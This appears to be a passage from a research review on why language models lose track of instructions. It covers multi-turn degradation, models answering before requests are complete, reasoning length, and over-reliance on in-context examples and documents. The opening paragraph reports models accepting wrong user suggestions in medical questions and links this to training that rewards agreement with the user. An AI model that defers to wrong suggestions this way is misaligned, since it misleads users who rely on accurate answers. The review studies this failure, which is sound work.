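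In medical questions, a later message can displace the model's judgement. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models by presenting the possible answers over several turns instead of all together. The models became less accurate and less likely to hold back from wrong suggestions, with average losses of up to 30 per cent. Models that had first declined to choose an answer then accepted right and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate, up to 50 per cent. This is closer to nearby text displacing the question, but training that rewards agreement with the user would produce the same behaviour.

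### Training on complete requests

Training may also teach models to answer immediately when they should wait for the remaining requirements. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models misread what the user wants in a conversation rather than losing any ability. In the snowball problem, the model answers as if the user had finished, although the user has more to say.

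If the ability is intact, a model should be able to learn from its own performance on complete requests. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) tested this in *Found in Conversation*. One copy of the model, the teacher, received all the information in one message. Another copy, the student, received the same information over several messages and learned to match the teacher. After training, models with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached 92 to 100 per cent of their single-message performance and largely kept their abilities on complete requests.

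So the gap comes mostly from training, at least in models of this size, and attention dilution does not make it unavoidable. The result does not show whether the student learned to wait for more information, to give less weight to its earlier answers, or both.

### Long reasoning

Reasoning models write a lot of their own text between the instruction and the answer. Laban and Hayashi tested two such models from 2025. When the instruction was split into pieces, OpenAI's o3 kept 64.1 per cent of its original performance and DeepSeek-R1 kept 60.8 per cent. The other 13 models kept between 50.5 and 66.1 per cent, so reasoning neither prevented the loss nor made it clearly worse.

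They did find that the two models' replies were 33 per cent longer on average, and that longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. This supports the early-assumption account more than explaining away, since the harm comes from what the extra text claims. Huang and colleagues describe a case where a flawed chain of reasoning carried over from one reply to the next, until the model concluded that a solvable problem was impossible. But only 6 of the 104 flagged replies by GPT-5.2 repeated a pattern of reasoning from an earlier reply.

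These results concern instructions that arrive over several messages, so they do not show whether a model loses an instruction within a single chain of reasoning. Yamaguchi's experiment comes closer to testing this. Qwen3-8B still solved many problems when its context contained the reasoning for a different problem. However, the experiment did not test whether the model obeys a constraint such as a word limit, which the reasoning might never mention.

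A direct test would give a model the same problem and constraint each time and vary the length of the reasoning. Repeating the constraint just before the answer would show whether distance matters, and replacing the reasoning with neutral text of the same length would separate the effect of its content from the effect of its length. If explaining away is the cause, repeating the constraint should help, and neutral text should reduce compliance only slightly. If length is the cause, neutral text should reduce compliance as much as real reasoning does.

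### Too much reliance on the context

In the opposite failure, the model depends so much on the supplied text that it doesn't learn what it would need without it. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, studied this in small models trained from scratch on four artificial tasks: operations on binary digits, operations on strings, arithmetic on remainders after division by 10, and the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter by a fixed number of places. Each training input contained worked examples followed by a question. The number of examples varied, while the task and its rule stayed the same.

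A model can solve such a task by learning the rule and storing it in its parameters, or by learning to infer the rule from the examples each time. To tell these apart, the researchers tested the models with examples that consistently followed a wrong rule. If the task is to flip a binary digit, correct examples turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, while the misleading ones leave both unchanged. A model that has stored the rule should still flip the digit, and one that depends on the examples should fail.

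Including more examples in the training inputs weakened the stored rule on some tasks but not all. The gap in accuracy between correct and misleading examples grew steadily with the number of examples on the binary and string tasks, changed only at the largest number on the cipher, and did not change on the arithmetic task.

They attribute the difference to how easy the examples made the task. They roughly measured difficulty by the average gradient size during training, which fell with more examples on the two tasks where the models came to depend on them, and stayed about the same or rose slightly on the other two. The measure is indirect, because gradients also shrink when a model predicts well for any other reason.

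This failure and explaining away can both arise because predictors compete for credit in training, and the competition favours the easiest one. For a story, the easiest predictor is the last few words, so the model learns too little about the premise. In the artificial tasks, it is the set of examples, so the model learns too little of the rule. What was easiest to use in training can therefore affect whether a model neglects its context or depends on it too much.

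Uzunoglu and colleagues found a similar effect when they fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on exam questions in law, health, economics and psychology. Every training question came with eight documents, and only the number on the question's subject varied. Models trained with eight relevant documents did better than models trained with irrelevant ones when the test documents supported the right answer, but worse when the test documents supported a wrong answer or when there were none.

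The researchers also trained only part of the network at a time to find out where the dependence arises. Updating only the attention components made the models do better with helpful documents but also made them easier to mislead with false ones. When only the feed-forward components were updated, which process each position separately, the models did better without documents and were harder to mislead.
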